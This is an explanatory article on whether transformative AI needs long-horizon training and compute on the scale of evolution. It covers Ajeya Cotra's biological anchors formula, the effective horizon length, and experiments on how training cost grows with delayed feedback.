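# Long-horizon training and evolution-scale compute as possible requirements for transformative AI

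## What does it mean to say that AI needs long-horizon training?

Long-horizon training is training in which an AI system gets feedback on how well it did only after days, months or years of experience. Someone balancing a pole on an open palm knows in under a second whether the last hand movement helped, because the pole either steadies or starts to fall. Someone running a company may wait months to find out whether a new product was a good idea, and years to find out whether the company itself was a good idea. Slower feedback leaves fewer attempts to learn from, so a founder gets only a handful in a career, compared with the thousands that someone balancing a pole can make in an afternoon.

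Forecasters disagree about what kind of training AI would need before it could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some think that some of the necessary skills resemble running a company, and that learning them could take almost as much computation as the evolution of human brains. Others think AI can learn nearly all the necessary skills from training with quick feedback, mostly by predicting text and imitating people. If they are right, such AI could arrive much sooner.

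The argument took its present form in July 2020, when Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI. The draft grew out of discussions with the technical advisers Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Cotra warned that it did not represent either man's views or Open Philanthropy's institutional view. In her public announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the numbers as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to post the main charts on social media.

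Earlier forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive by asking when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Cotra said they had underestimated how much it would take to find the program that makes such a computer intelligent. In modern AI, that search is called training, and most of the argument is about how much computation it requires.

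### How training works

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine what it computes. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters.

The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are useless. The computer improves the parameters through a procedure called gradient descent. It runs the network on some examples, scores the outputs, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have improved the score. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times.

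Training methods differ in where the score comes from. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a network that sees a million photographs, each labeled "dog" or "cat". Next-word prediction works the same way, except that nobody has to write the labels because the text already contains them. In reinforcement learning, the system isn't given the right answers. It acts, and at some point it receives a reward, for example for winning a game. The training procedure then has to work out which of the earlier moves helped. This problem, called credit assignment, gets harder as the number of moves grows.

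Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.) The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Google's PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP according to the research group Epoch AI, a little over one order of magnitude more.

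The forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. On the AXRP podcast, Cotra put this numerically as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The definition doesn't specify how the system works internally or whether it is one program or many. Cotra assumed a single trained model, with many copies working throughout the economy, so that she could estimate its cost.

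### Measuring the delay

Cotra calls the quantity in dispute the effective horizon length. It is the average amount of experience a model must go through after a very slight change to its parameters before anyone can tell with reasonable confidence whether the change made it better or worse. In the interview she gave examples of increasing length. A language model gets its result after a single word, and a model that plays StarCraft gets one after a game of perhaps ten minutes. A student may work on a hard textbook problem for an hour before checking the answer. An animal lives for years before its success or failure at reproducing provides one data point for natural selection.

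The unit is the subjective second, the amount of a model's experience that corresponds to one second for a human. People read about three or four words a second, so three or four words of text count as one subjective second for a language model, however fast it processes them. By this measure, GPT-3's training text of 300 billion words and word fragments is about 3,000 years of reading.

Judging a change can take a lot of experience because of chance as well as delay. Cotra's written definition, which AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes at length, covers both, but in the interview she separated them. An image classifier that got feedback on only half of its guesses, chosen by coin toss, would need more images, but no guess would depend on any other, so a computer could process them all in parallel. Making a pot of coffee gives a perfectly clear result, but only after a chain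 of steps that have to happen in order. Cotra was fairly willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but less willing to assume that their horizons would stay the same, because horizons were already growing. The systems that played Atari games in 2015 took account of rewards only about seven seconds ahead, and by 2020 the figure for Dota and StarCraft was five to ten minutes.

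People who discuss horizons often confuse how long a task takes, how long feedback takes to arrive, and how long the computer runs.

The best-known measure of task length is the task time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of the tasks that an AI completes half the time. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, explains that length here means the time the tasks take people. The horizon in Cotra's estimate is instead the interval between one piece of feedback and the next during the AI's training. Alexander's retrospective conflates the two. It rules out the version of Cotra's estimate with a horizon of seconds because METR found that AI systems now manage tasks of an hour or more. But if a model learned from feedback every few seconds and could then do a job that takes a person several hours, that would be evidence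 for short horizons.

A long task can come with quick feedback. A programmer might need months to rewrite a large piece of software, while automatic tests check each part in minutes. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), when tasks are easy to check, companies can train on them more easily and the AI can keep working at a problem until the checks succeed. Tests shorten the horizon only if they run along the way, because with a single test at the end, the model still has to do all the work before it gets a score.

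A short task can also have late feedback. Choosing which start-up to fund may take an afternoon, but the result becomes clear years later. The model does not have to keep running in the meantime. Cotra expected that simulating the rest of the world would usually take much less computation than running the model. If so, the effective horizon could be far shorter than the calendar delay.

Faster hardware and parallel attempts can both shorten long-horizon training. Cotra imagined a model that spends a few subjective years proving a theorem or writing a novel while a few hours pass in the data centre, or roughly nine thousand times human speed. Engineers can also run many attempts in parallel. She told the AXRP podcast that training on 100 million data points might take only 1,000 successive steps, with 100,000 data points in each. Both methods leave the number of operations about the same,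 and neither speeds up events outside the computer. The AI Futures Project observes that an AI in a data centre cannot practise founding real companies a billion times a day, and Cotra accordingly expected contact with humans to supply only a tiny part of the data in a long-horizon run.

### The argument and the main reply

With these terms in place, the case for very expensive training takes four steps:

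1. Transformative work requires some skills whose results show only after months or years.
2. A model can acquire those skills only by training on feedback that comes equally late.
3. The cost of training rises with the delay, because the model has to keep working until each piece of feedback arrives.
4. Training a transformative model could therefore take an amount of computation approaching what evolution spent on producing human brains.

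Step 3 is mostly arithmetic. A million attempts at a one-second task add up to less than twelve days of experience, while a million attempts at a one-year task add up to a million years, about 30 million times as much. Cotra's formula for training compute multiplies the horizon, the model's computation per subjective second, and the number of data points. Her median estimates range from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to about 10^38 for long ones.

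Steps 1 and 2 are harder to establish. Cotra mainly had in mind the skill of learning itself. She thought that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person does, but gradient descent needs vastly more examples than a person. Her best guess at a remedy was meta-learning, which means training a model to learn new skills by itself. But finding out which of two models learns better could take months or years of experience, much as each round of natural selection took a generation.

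Critics mostly dispute step 2. They argue that a model need not live through a company's first ten years to learn how to run one, because people who have done so have left written accounts and can give demonstrations. Predicting those accounts and imitating those people gives the model feedback within seconds. Many long tasks can also be broken into short ones. Karnofsky points out that a model that can read a half-finished essay and write a good next sentence can produce a whole essay by repeating that step. Human judges can also reward a sensible move before its results are in, which Cotra compares to adults approving of homework and tooth-brushing long before either brings any benefit. The model might still need some practice with late feedback, but perhaps so little that it hardly affects the total. Cotra listed most of these possibilities herself. She called horizon length her biggest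 source of uncertainty and thought any value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible.

### Two estimates that involve evolution

Cotra made two estimates that draw on the comparison with evolution in step 4. Her long-horizon estimate is the computation needed to train a model somewhat larger than the human brain if each data point lasted something like a year. Her other estimate, the evolution anchor, is the total computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP. It requires no assumption about the finished model's size or horizon. Cotra wrote explicitly that the case for long horizons was not a claim that training would take as much computation as natural selection, and she gave the evolution anchor substantially less weight than the estimates that start from the brain.

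The two central estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. This gap is small for a forecast whose possible answers span about 22 orders of magnitude, but it means that a training run of 10^38 FLOP would use only 0.1% of evolution's total compute.

Both estimates assume that engineers may have no quick way to reproduce abilities that natural selection, with feedback roughly once a generation, took hundreds of millions of years to produce. If engineers do have a quick way, both figures are too high. Otherwise, either estimate could still be wrong without the other being wrong. Karnofsky considers the evolution anchor very conservative because machine learning can make progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. Even if he is right, a model might still need a year of experience for each useful piece of feedback. It is also possible that feedback comes every few seconds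 but the search for the right model takes so many attempts that the total compute rivals evolution's.

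## Does training cost grow with the length of the feedback loop?

In Cotra's model, training compute rises in direct proportion to the horizon, which is the wait for feedback. Part of this relationship follows from how she defined the horizon. The rest is a claim about how machines learn, which researchers have tested on a small scale.

### The formula

Cotra estimates the computation for a training run as follows:

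training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters, gives the number of data points the model needs. A data point is a stretch of experience long enough to yield useful feedback, such as a single word or a year of running a company. The formula multiplies these three quantities, just as a builder could estimate the labor cost of a housing estate by multiplying the number of houses by the days each house takes and the wages per day.

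Cotra used a central value of 10^16 for F, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, to allow for the state of network design in 2020.

Cotra derived the parameter count, P, from F. In common kinds of neural network, each parameter takes part in roughly 1 to 100 operations every time the network processes an input. She expected a transformative model to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second, based on how fast people speak, read and react, and how often synapses fire. She settled on about 30 operations per parameter per second. Dividing F by this figure gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

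The constants K ≈ 1,700 and α ≈ 0.8 come from a scaling law, an equation fitted to data on the amount of training that networks of different sizes need. Because α is below 1, the number of data points needed grows more slowly than the number of parameters. A network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points. A network with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter.

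The unit of H has confused some readers of the draft because Cotra defined the horizon as an amount of data but measured it in seconds. The two are consistent if the model takes in data at a fixed rate, as a person does when reading. In the formula, H is the number of subjective seconds per data point, so multiplying FLOP per second by H and by the number of data points gives FLOP.

It is also easy to count data points inconsistently. If each of the 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments) in GPT-3's training text counts as a data point, each data point lasts about a third of a subjective second. But GPT-3 could read up to 2,048 tokens at once, so the same text could also count as about 150 million data points of that length, each lasting about eleven minutes. Both counts add up to the same 3,000 years of reading. Which one to use depends on the skill, because a grammatical slip shows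 up within a word or two, while a contradiction in a story may take pages to show up. The horizon therefore depends on what the model is learning, and the same model can have many horizons.

### Three worked horizons

Cotra divided the possible horizons into short, medium and long ranges, with midpoints of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. With the central values above, each second of horizon adds about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP to the training compute. The table shows the results next to the medians in her draft.

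| Horizon | Total experience in training | Formula with central values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 660 million years | 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP |
| 8.8 hours | 650 billion years | 2 × 10^35 FLOP | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| 1 year | 650 trillion years | 2 × 10^38 FLOP | 10^38 FLOP |

The formula's results are about 20, 7 and 2 times higher than Cotra's medians. They need not match, because she gave each factor a probability distribution, combined the distributions, and reported a rounded median of the result. When some of the distributions are lopsided, that median can differ considerably from the result of plugging in each factor's central value.

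Cotra also applied the formula to a much smaller problem, a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters. The answer was 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. She thought this might explain why nobody had done it. (Anyone who checks the sum in the draft should know that it misprints the number of parameters as 10^11, which would give 4 × 10^26.)

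Real training would probably mix horizons, since even a long task like founding a company requires short-horizon skills such as writing a clear email. H is then the average over all the data points, and a few very long ones can dominate it. If 99% of the data points last a second and 1% last a year, the average is more than three and a half days, and training the model takes about 2 × 10^36 FLOP.

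Cotra also tried a version in which long data points become steadily rarer. A fraction q of the data has a horizon of one second, the same fraction of what remains has a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody knows the right value of q for a transformative model, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the training compute by about five orders of magnitude.

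### Does a larger model need proportionally more data?

Two years after Cotra's draft, researchers at Google's DeepMind trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters, to find the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They found that the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which means that α in the formula is 1.

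nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked what this meant for Cotra's estimates. α and K describe one curve, so changing α to 1 also requires a new K that still fits the models people have trained. Leaving K at 1,700 would multiply the data by almost 800. Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made both changes in a reply to nostalgebraist. If a transformative model were 100,000 times larger than existing models, it would need ten times more computation than Cotra had estimated, since 100,000^0.2 is 10. Hilton thought this would push the forecast back by a few years.

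Others in the discussion disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, pointed out that the finding let companies train better models with the same computation, which should bring transformative AI closer. nostalgebraist agreed that it should, but noted that Cotra's model gives the opposite result. Cotra tied the size of the transformative model to the brain, so better training of smaller models does not bring her predicted date forward. Her distribution for α already gave substantial weight to values of 1 and above.

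The value of α affects all horizons equally. If it raises the compute needed for training with 32-second feedback tenfold, it does the same for one-year feedback, so the millionfold gap between the two comes entirely from H.

### Why late feedback makes learning harder

Late feedback does more than lengthen each attempt. It is also harder to learn from.

In reinforcement learning, the training procedure makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Success is good evidence that an action was right if it was the only action in the attempt. But when a successful attempt consists of fifty actions, the procedure makes all fifty more likely, including any that did nothing or got in the way. These errors cancel out over many attempts, because a useless action occurs about as often in failures as in successes. The number of attempts needed grows with the number of actions that share a reward.

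*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) gives an example from AI agents learning to use websites. Agents that had 20 steps for each task learned slowly, and at first they associated going back a page or trying random links with high rewards. But on complicated sites, where an agent has to look around, agents with more steps did better than agents with fewer.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, set out the mathematics. For an attempt with H actions, where H now counts actions rather than seconds, a simple training procedure estimates how to change the parameters like this:

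estimated change = (R − b) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_H)

R is the score at the end of the attempt, and b is a typical score for comparison. Each g is the change to the parameters that would make one action more likely. A single score multiplies the whole sum, so every action adds some noise to the estimate. If the g terms are roughly independent and no single action has much influence on the score, the variance of the estimate, the usual measure of noise, grows almost in proportion to H. Averaging over ten times as many attempts reduces the variance tenfold, so a task with ten times as many actions needs about ten times as many attempts to keep the noise the same.

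Each of those repetitions also takes ten times as long, so total training compute would grow with the square of H if nothing offset the extra noise. A longer attempt also contains more actions to learn from, which can make up for some or all of that noise. How much they make up for, and so how fast compute grows, differs from task to task.

Longer tasks also make exploration harder. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a five-step task in 59% of attempts, but a fifty-step task in only about 0.5%. Many training methods for language models run several attempts at the same task and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. If the model is scored only at the end and every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing. As long as the model's accuracy per step stays the same, the number of attempts needed for a first success grows exponentially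 with the length of the task, which is much faster than the proportional growth in Cotra's formula.

Her definition covers this case. If a model needs 200 attempts before anyone can tell whether a change helped, its effective horizon, H, is roughly 200 attempts. Because H includes noise and rare rewards as well as delay, the amount of training is proportional to H by definition, which makes the formula less informative. Researchers need to test whether H itself grows in proportion to the delay, which would justify setting H to one year for a task with a year's delay.

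### A test with handwritten digits

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) ran the most direct test in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. At each step, a network saw a random digit, named it, and immediately got one point if it was right and none if it was wrong. Its answer did not affect which digits came next.

The experimenters then made training harder by changing how it assigned credit. With a horizon of 1, each answer got credit only for its own point. With longer horizons, each answer also got credit for later points, which it had no effect on, and each point counted less than the one before (99.2% as much at the longest horizon, 256). The task itself stayed the same, so any extra compute was needed because it was harder to tell which answer had earned which point.

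Hilton and colleagues predicted the result mathematically. They showed that the noise in the estimated change to the parameters is approximately

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

where h is the horizon. Σ is the noise that the task produces even with immediate feedback, and Π reflects the noise from misplaced credit. With a horizon of 1, the bracket is zero and only Σ remains. With a horizon of 256, the bracket is about 254. The amount of practice should therefore consist of a fixed part plus a part that grows in proportion to the horizon.

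To check this, they trained networks of many sizes on up to 33 million digits each and counted how many digits each network needed to train on to reach 99% accuracy. The counts closely followed the prediction, though less well for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the count even fell slightly as the horizon grew, which they attributed to poorly chosen training settings.

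The fixed part matters a lot at short horizons but hardly at all at long ones. Suppose a task takes 100 units of practice plus one more for each step of horizon. Lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 256 raises the total from 101 units to 356, about 3.5 times as much. Lengthening it from 10,000 steps to 100,000 raises the total almost tenfold.

These made-up numbers are close to the results with the digits. Hilton and colleagues also fitted equations for the amount of computation at which each network size is the best choice. As the horizon increases from 1 to 256, that amount rises by a factor of only about two to five, depending on the size of the network. The factor is uncertain because the larger networks hadn't trained for long enough at long horizons.

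Cotra's formula has no fixed part. If learning to do transformative work had a fixed part like the one for learning to read digits, her estimates for long horizons would be too high, but the corrected estimates would still be enormous. With a fixed part of 100, a horizon of 30 million steps, about the number of seconds in a year, requires 300,000 times as much training as a horizon of one step, rather than the 30 million times implied by strict proportionality. Hilton and colleagues were unsure whether the fixed part would be negligible in any realistic task.

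The experiment provides little evidence about exploration. A network that guesses digits at random is right one time in ten, so it always has some successes to learn from, whereas a beginner at a fifty-step task may have none. The points also arrived immediately, so the feedback wasn't really delayed, but the training procedure didn't make use of that.

Results from more realistic tasks are consistent with horizon length mattering, but they don't isolate its effect. In the same study, networks learning the video game Dota 2 needed around 2,000 times as much training as networks of the same size learning to name digits with a horizon of 1. Dota 2 has much longer delays between actions and results, but it also differs from naming digits in almost every other way. Hilton and colleagues suggested horizon length as a plausible explanation for such differences but did not claim to have shown it.

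Their main conclusion was that a longer horizon multiplies the cost of training a model of a given size but has little effect on how fast that cost grows with model size. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites this result in support of a training method that adjusts the number of steps an agent may take based on its current ability.

### Longer chains of reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, studied a case closer to current AI systems by training language models on logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave a list of facts and rules and several possible conclusions, only one of which followed from the facts. For each of the others, the puzzle generator had built an equally long proof and then removed or reversed one of the facts it depended on, so the model couldn't easily find the answer by a shortcut. The reward depended only on the final answer.

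The experimenters varied how many layers of reasoning the proof needed and counted the training steps until the model got 90% of the puzzles right. They repeated this for five systems of logic. The simplest had only "if–then" rules, and the others added "and", "not", "or" and "for all", one at a time.

In the simplest system, the number of training steps rose as the depth of the proof to the power 1.05, so doubling the depth slightly more than doubled the training. In the richest system the power was 2.60, and doubling the depth took about six times as much training. The curves fitted the data very closely, and the pattern held for several reinforcement learning methods. Starting with easier puzzles and working up made training considerably more efficient.

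All five systems received feedback at the end of the task, yet the amount of training they needed grew with task length at very different rates. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on what the model has to learn, and a formula that multiplies by the horizon can be too low as well as too high. Part of the difference may come from how Wang and colleagues measured length. A rule with "and" needs several facts, each of which may need its own proof, so two proofs with the same number of layers can contain very different amounts of reasoning. The count of training steps also leaves out the compute used in each step, which would normally rise as the model writes longer answers.

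### When training becomes unstable

In all these experiments, more training eventually produced a model that could do the task. With long tasks, this doesn't always happen.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built sets of tasks that had the same rules and needed the same kind of reasoning, but took different numbers of actions to complete. They varied the number of empty cells in Sudoku, for example. They also used Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam, and tasks on websites. The main experiments used a small, 1.7-billion-parameter language model, according to a summary by LabIndex.

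Longer action sequences alone made training severely unstable. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), another summary of the study, describes steady improvement on shorter puzzles and a sudden collapse in performance on longer ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to problems with exploration and credit assignment. A model that makes one mistake near the end of a long puzzle gets a failing score, and training then discourages all the correct moves before the mistake.

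If the computation needed rises in proportion to the horizon, a company with a thousand times more computation can train on tasks a thousand times longer, but more of the same training doesn't help if training collapses. Kim and colleagues studied whether training worked at each length and what would rescue it, so their results don't show how much computation a successful run would need at ten or a hundred times the length.

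The experimenters found that training became stable again when the model made fewer separate decisions. They let it fill in several cells in a single move, or rewarded it for finishing part of the puzzle. According to LabIndex, training eventually collapsed if they lengthened the sequences again. This is good evidence that the number of decisions caused the instability, since the puzzles hadn't changed. Models trained in the stable setting could also solve longer puzzles than any they had practised on. WisPaper reports that models trained on grids with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45, but struggled when a puzzle required a technique they hadn't learned.

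These horizons are measured in decisions, whereas Cotra's are measured in seconds. Choosing a start-up to fund is one decision whose result takes years to appear, while a chess player may make forty decisions in ten minutes. If the main obstacle is working out which decisions deserve credit, the chess game may be harder to learn from, and a calendar year need not amount to 30 million steps. But if the model has to run throughout the year, it still uses a year of computation, even if each decision is easy to evaluate.

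The difficulty also depends on the training method. Zheng and colleagues compared standard reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, a method that makes small random changes to all the model's parameters, tests each altered version on the whole task, and moves the parameters towards the versions that scored well. Because it scores each version as a whole, it doesn't need to determine which action earned the reward, and that source of noise doesn't grow with the number of actions.

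They tested both methods on Sudoku puzzles that needed at least 5, 10 or 15 moves, using about the same amount of computation for each method. The results were competitive at 5 and 10 moves. At 15, evolution strategies beat the best version of GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, by 12.5 percentage points. The experiment was small, with only 32 test puzzles at each length, so the lead amounts to four puzzles. Evolution strategies also don't reduce the computation needed to run the task, because every altered version of the model still has to work through it to the end.

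More data doesn't necessarily fix a method that handles long tasks badly. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied systems that learn from recordings of past behaviour without acting themselves. Standard methods failed on complex long tasks even with a billion recorded steps and larger models, while methods that shortened the horizon did much better. For forecasters, such failures could mean either that long-horizon training will take more compute than Cotra's formula implies, or that engineers will avoid it because methods that use less compute to learn the same skills already work better.

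### Can forecasters use the formula?

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, reviews the evidence on the hypothesis that the computation needed to learn a task depends on the model's size and the task's horizon, with the same exponent for every task. If this were true and horizons could be measured, forecasters could estimate how much computation it would take to train a model to run a company before anyone tried it. The review puts the horizon for running a company up to eight orders of magnitude above that for balancing a pole.

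The theoretical evidence weakly favoured the view that training cost grows with the length of the feedback loop. In reinforcement learning, longer horizons make estimates noisier, and removing the noise takes proportionally more samples. Several results in statistics also suggest that the amount of data needed should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, as DeepMind found for language models.

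The experimental evidence was inconclusive because the measured exponents varied widely between tasks. A commenter on the review put the range at about 0.3 to 1.6 and roughly estimated that this left the number of data points needed for a transformative model uncertain by at least 15 orders of magnitude. The reviewer thought many of the measurements were wrong and put more than a 50% chance on the true exponent being 1. But if world-class teams had got the exponents wrong, measuring the horizon of a task would also be hard. It would take many careful training runs, which only a handful of organisations could afford, and the result would apply only to the training methods they had tried.

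The reviewer also questioned what a task's horizon means when training has several stages. A language model first learns to predict the next token, with almost instant feedback, and later learns from human ratings of whole answers. Applying the formula to the whole run with the longer horizon would greatly overstate the compute needed, because most of the learning happens in the first stage. One could instead apply the formula to each stage separately and add up the results. The reviewer had not tested this, but suggested that fairly simple experiments could.

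The reviewer tentatively concluded that the formula is of little use for predicting how much computation transformative AI will need, though it might still offer qualitative insight. In the discussion that followed, the reviewer recommended keeping a broad range of horizons, as Cotra had, but giving more weight to the shorter ones, because researchers had often found ways to turn long tasks into short training problems. Someone learning to run a company probably gets much of the important feedback in far less time than months or years. But nobody knew how to divide the job into shorter lessons, or how much each mattered.

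## Why might transformative AI need practice over months or years?

A new employee knows little about the company's software, products or customers, and learns most of it on the job. Cotra took horizons of months or years seriously mainly because she thought that a transformative model would have to learn in much the same way, and that training a model to learn well could be very slow.

### The argument from evolution

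Cotra saw two ways a single model could speed up economic growth tenfold, as her definition of transformative AI required. It could take over so many jobs that large parts of the economy ran at the speed of computers. Or it could do the hardest parts of research and engineering, and so bring forward another technology that speeds up growth, such as running copies of human brains on computers. Either way, the model would keep encountering things its training data didn't cover, because every employer has its own procedures and a research field changes with each discovery. Human researchers would be too slow to explain every new development to the model. Cotra concluded that it would have to learn new skills and ideas about as efficiently as a person does.

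The AI systems of 2020 needed far more practice than people do. Professional StarCraft and Dota players usually train for a few years. By Cotra's count, DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota, trained on 7,000. If a professional needs four years, AlphaStar needed 100,000 times as much practice. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language.

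Cotra thought AI needed so much practice because gradient descent applies the same simple rule to every example. A player who loses a game can work out that they attacked two minutes too late, and change only that. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters a little and needs many more games to separate the same lesson from the noise. Researchers had used it for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubted that anyone would soon write a learning procedure as good as a person's. The alternative was meta-learning, in which gradient descent slowly finds a network that has its own, faster way of learning.

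Natural selection has already produced brains that can learn within an animal's lifetime. Crows can solve puzzles that their ancestors never encountered, and dogs learn over several months to guide the blind or herd sheep. Cotra inferred that selection had improved the machinery of learning, including attention, motivation and the way a brain develops in childhood, over hundreds of millions of generations. A generation probably lasted several months or years for most of that time. If it took a generation for selection to separate better learners from worse ones, engineers might need as long to tell which of two models learns better. She called this a "naive" default and said the real figure could be much lower.

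The training run she found easiest to imagine would recreate some of the conditions of evolution. Many copies of a model would live together in rich simulated worlds for episodes of several subjective years, competing for rewards and forming alliances. Reinforcement learning or an evolutionary method would favour whatever behaviour had earned the most reward. A slightly cleverer agent would win more allies and outwit more rivals, pushing the others to become cleverer too. OpenAI had tried this on a tiny scale with hide-and-seek, where teams of agents developed strategies and counter-strategies they hadn't been taught.

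### The cost of learning a new video game

In 2020 Cotra knew of no strong demonstration of a model learning something that takes a person more than a few minutes, such as a new video game. She thought the models might be too small and their horizons too short. To see whether fixing both would be expensive, she estimated the cost of learning video games with a network smaller than a mouse's brain and a horizon of one hour. Her estimate was $200 million.

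A model with 3 × 10^9 parameters would need about 65 billion data points of an hour each under Cotra's formula, or more than seven million years of play. It would also need many different games, because it could memorise how to play repeated ones without getting better at learning. AI Futures Project points out that nobody can have an AI beat a billion video games, partly because a billion games don't exist. Cotra explicitly assumed that training data would not be a bottleneck. Training environments for transformative work are even harder to supply, because a simulated company or research field takes far more effort to build than a game.

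She also considered a possibility that would require much less compute. Evolution's slow feedback shaped the genome, which guided the growth of the brain. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, and the transformative model in her estimate has about 400,000 times as many parameters as the genome has bytes. If only a genome's worth of parameters had to be learned from feedback that takes years, her median estimate would fall from 10^38 to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

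Cotra was sceptical, partly because of the same video-game example. Mice and people have genomes of about the same size, so a genome-sized search for a good game-learner should have cost only a little over $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried meta-learning without producing one. But their failure is weak evidence against a small core of long-horizon learning, because the search needs a design to start from, and nobody knew how to design a network that grows from so few parameters as a brain grows from a genome.

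### Does a generation set the horizon?

The video-game example is hard to reconcile with the argument about generations. Cotra set the horizon at an hour because people learn to play a game in hours. She didn't base it on the lifespan of a mouse, even though she used the mouse to choose the size of the network.

The length of a generation is weak evidence of how long it takes to compare two learners. Natural selection needed a generation because it could act only through survival and reproduction, which also depend on luck and on traits other than learning. A mouse that learns quickly may still die in a flood, and its number of offspring also depends on its eyesight, digestion and resistance to disease. Engineers can test learning separately by giving two models the same unfamiliar task and comparing the results, as a psychologist can compare two mice in a maze without waiting for them to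 reproduce.

Months could still be the right figure because some learning takes months to observe. A few hours may be enough to tell whether a newcomer to a scientific field understands a paper, but not whether they will develop good judgment about which experiments to run. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, METR estimates that new employees settle in and start to produce economic value after about a month. If every data point in training lasted one working month of 167 hours, the central values in Cotra's formula would give about 4 × 10^36 FLOP. That is one-fiftieth of the figure for a one-year horizon, but still enormous.

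This estimate assumes that a model has to practise month-long learning a month at a time. But month-long learning might consist of abilities that a model can practise separately. Someone who spends a year learning a field reads papers, tries things, notices mistakes and writes down what worked. A model that did each of these well might need very little practice at year-long learning.

AI Futures Project similarly argues that Mark Zuckerberg didn't need a separate skill of carrying out twenty-year projects to build Facebook over twenty years. He worked on one stage at a time, first programming the website, then raising money and hiring people. This took the skills for each stage and more general ones, such as learning new skills and choosing which to use. The group expects that going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks takes more new skills than going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year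 tasks. Cotra noted that people can work towards results more than a generation away, although evolution supposedly trained them with feedback about once a generation. Some human abilities must therefore extend beyond the horizon on which they evolved.

The same essay by AI Futures Project also gives reasons to think that such skills are hard to acquire. By adulthood, people have had plenty of practice at long tasks, from writing term papers to keeping up friendships, and they inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, in which animals had to find mates and avoid predators. The group guessed that AI training, by contrast, was perhaps 90% next-word prediction and 9% short exercises. Its example was Anthropic's model Claude, which wandered for hours through Pokémon levels that a person could finish in minutes, forgetting where it was and repeating itself. That example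 is now dated, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed.

### Learning without long episodes

Language models were already capable of one form of meta-learning when Cotra wrote her draft. If a prompt defines an invented word, a model can use the word correctly in its reply without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning because the model learns from its context window, the text it can take into account at once. GPT-3 was good enough at it that OpenAI titled the paper about the model *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

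Next-word prediction can train a network to learn from what it has just read, without any long episodes. A novel introduces a character and then mentions her again, and a textbook defines a symbol before using it in an equation. A network that picks up the name or symbol from the earlier text will predict the later text better. Gradient descent therefore favours networks that learn this way, and it gets feedback on that learning with every word.

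Cotra knew about these results and didn't think they refuted her argument. As far as she could tell, GPT-3's successes were mostly on tasks that a person would already understand from the description and could do in under a minute. She would have expected this from a model with a short horizon, and she thought learning a new game was a better test.

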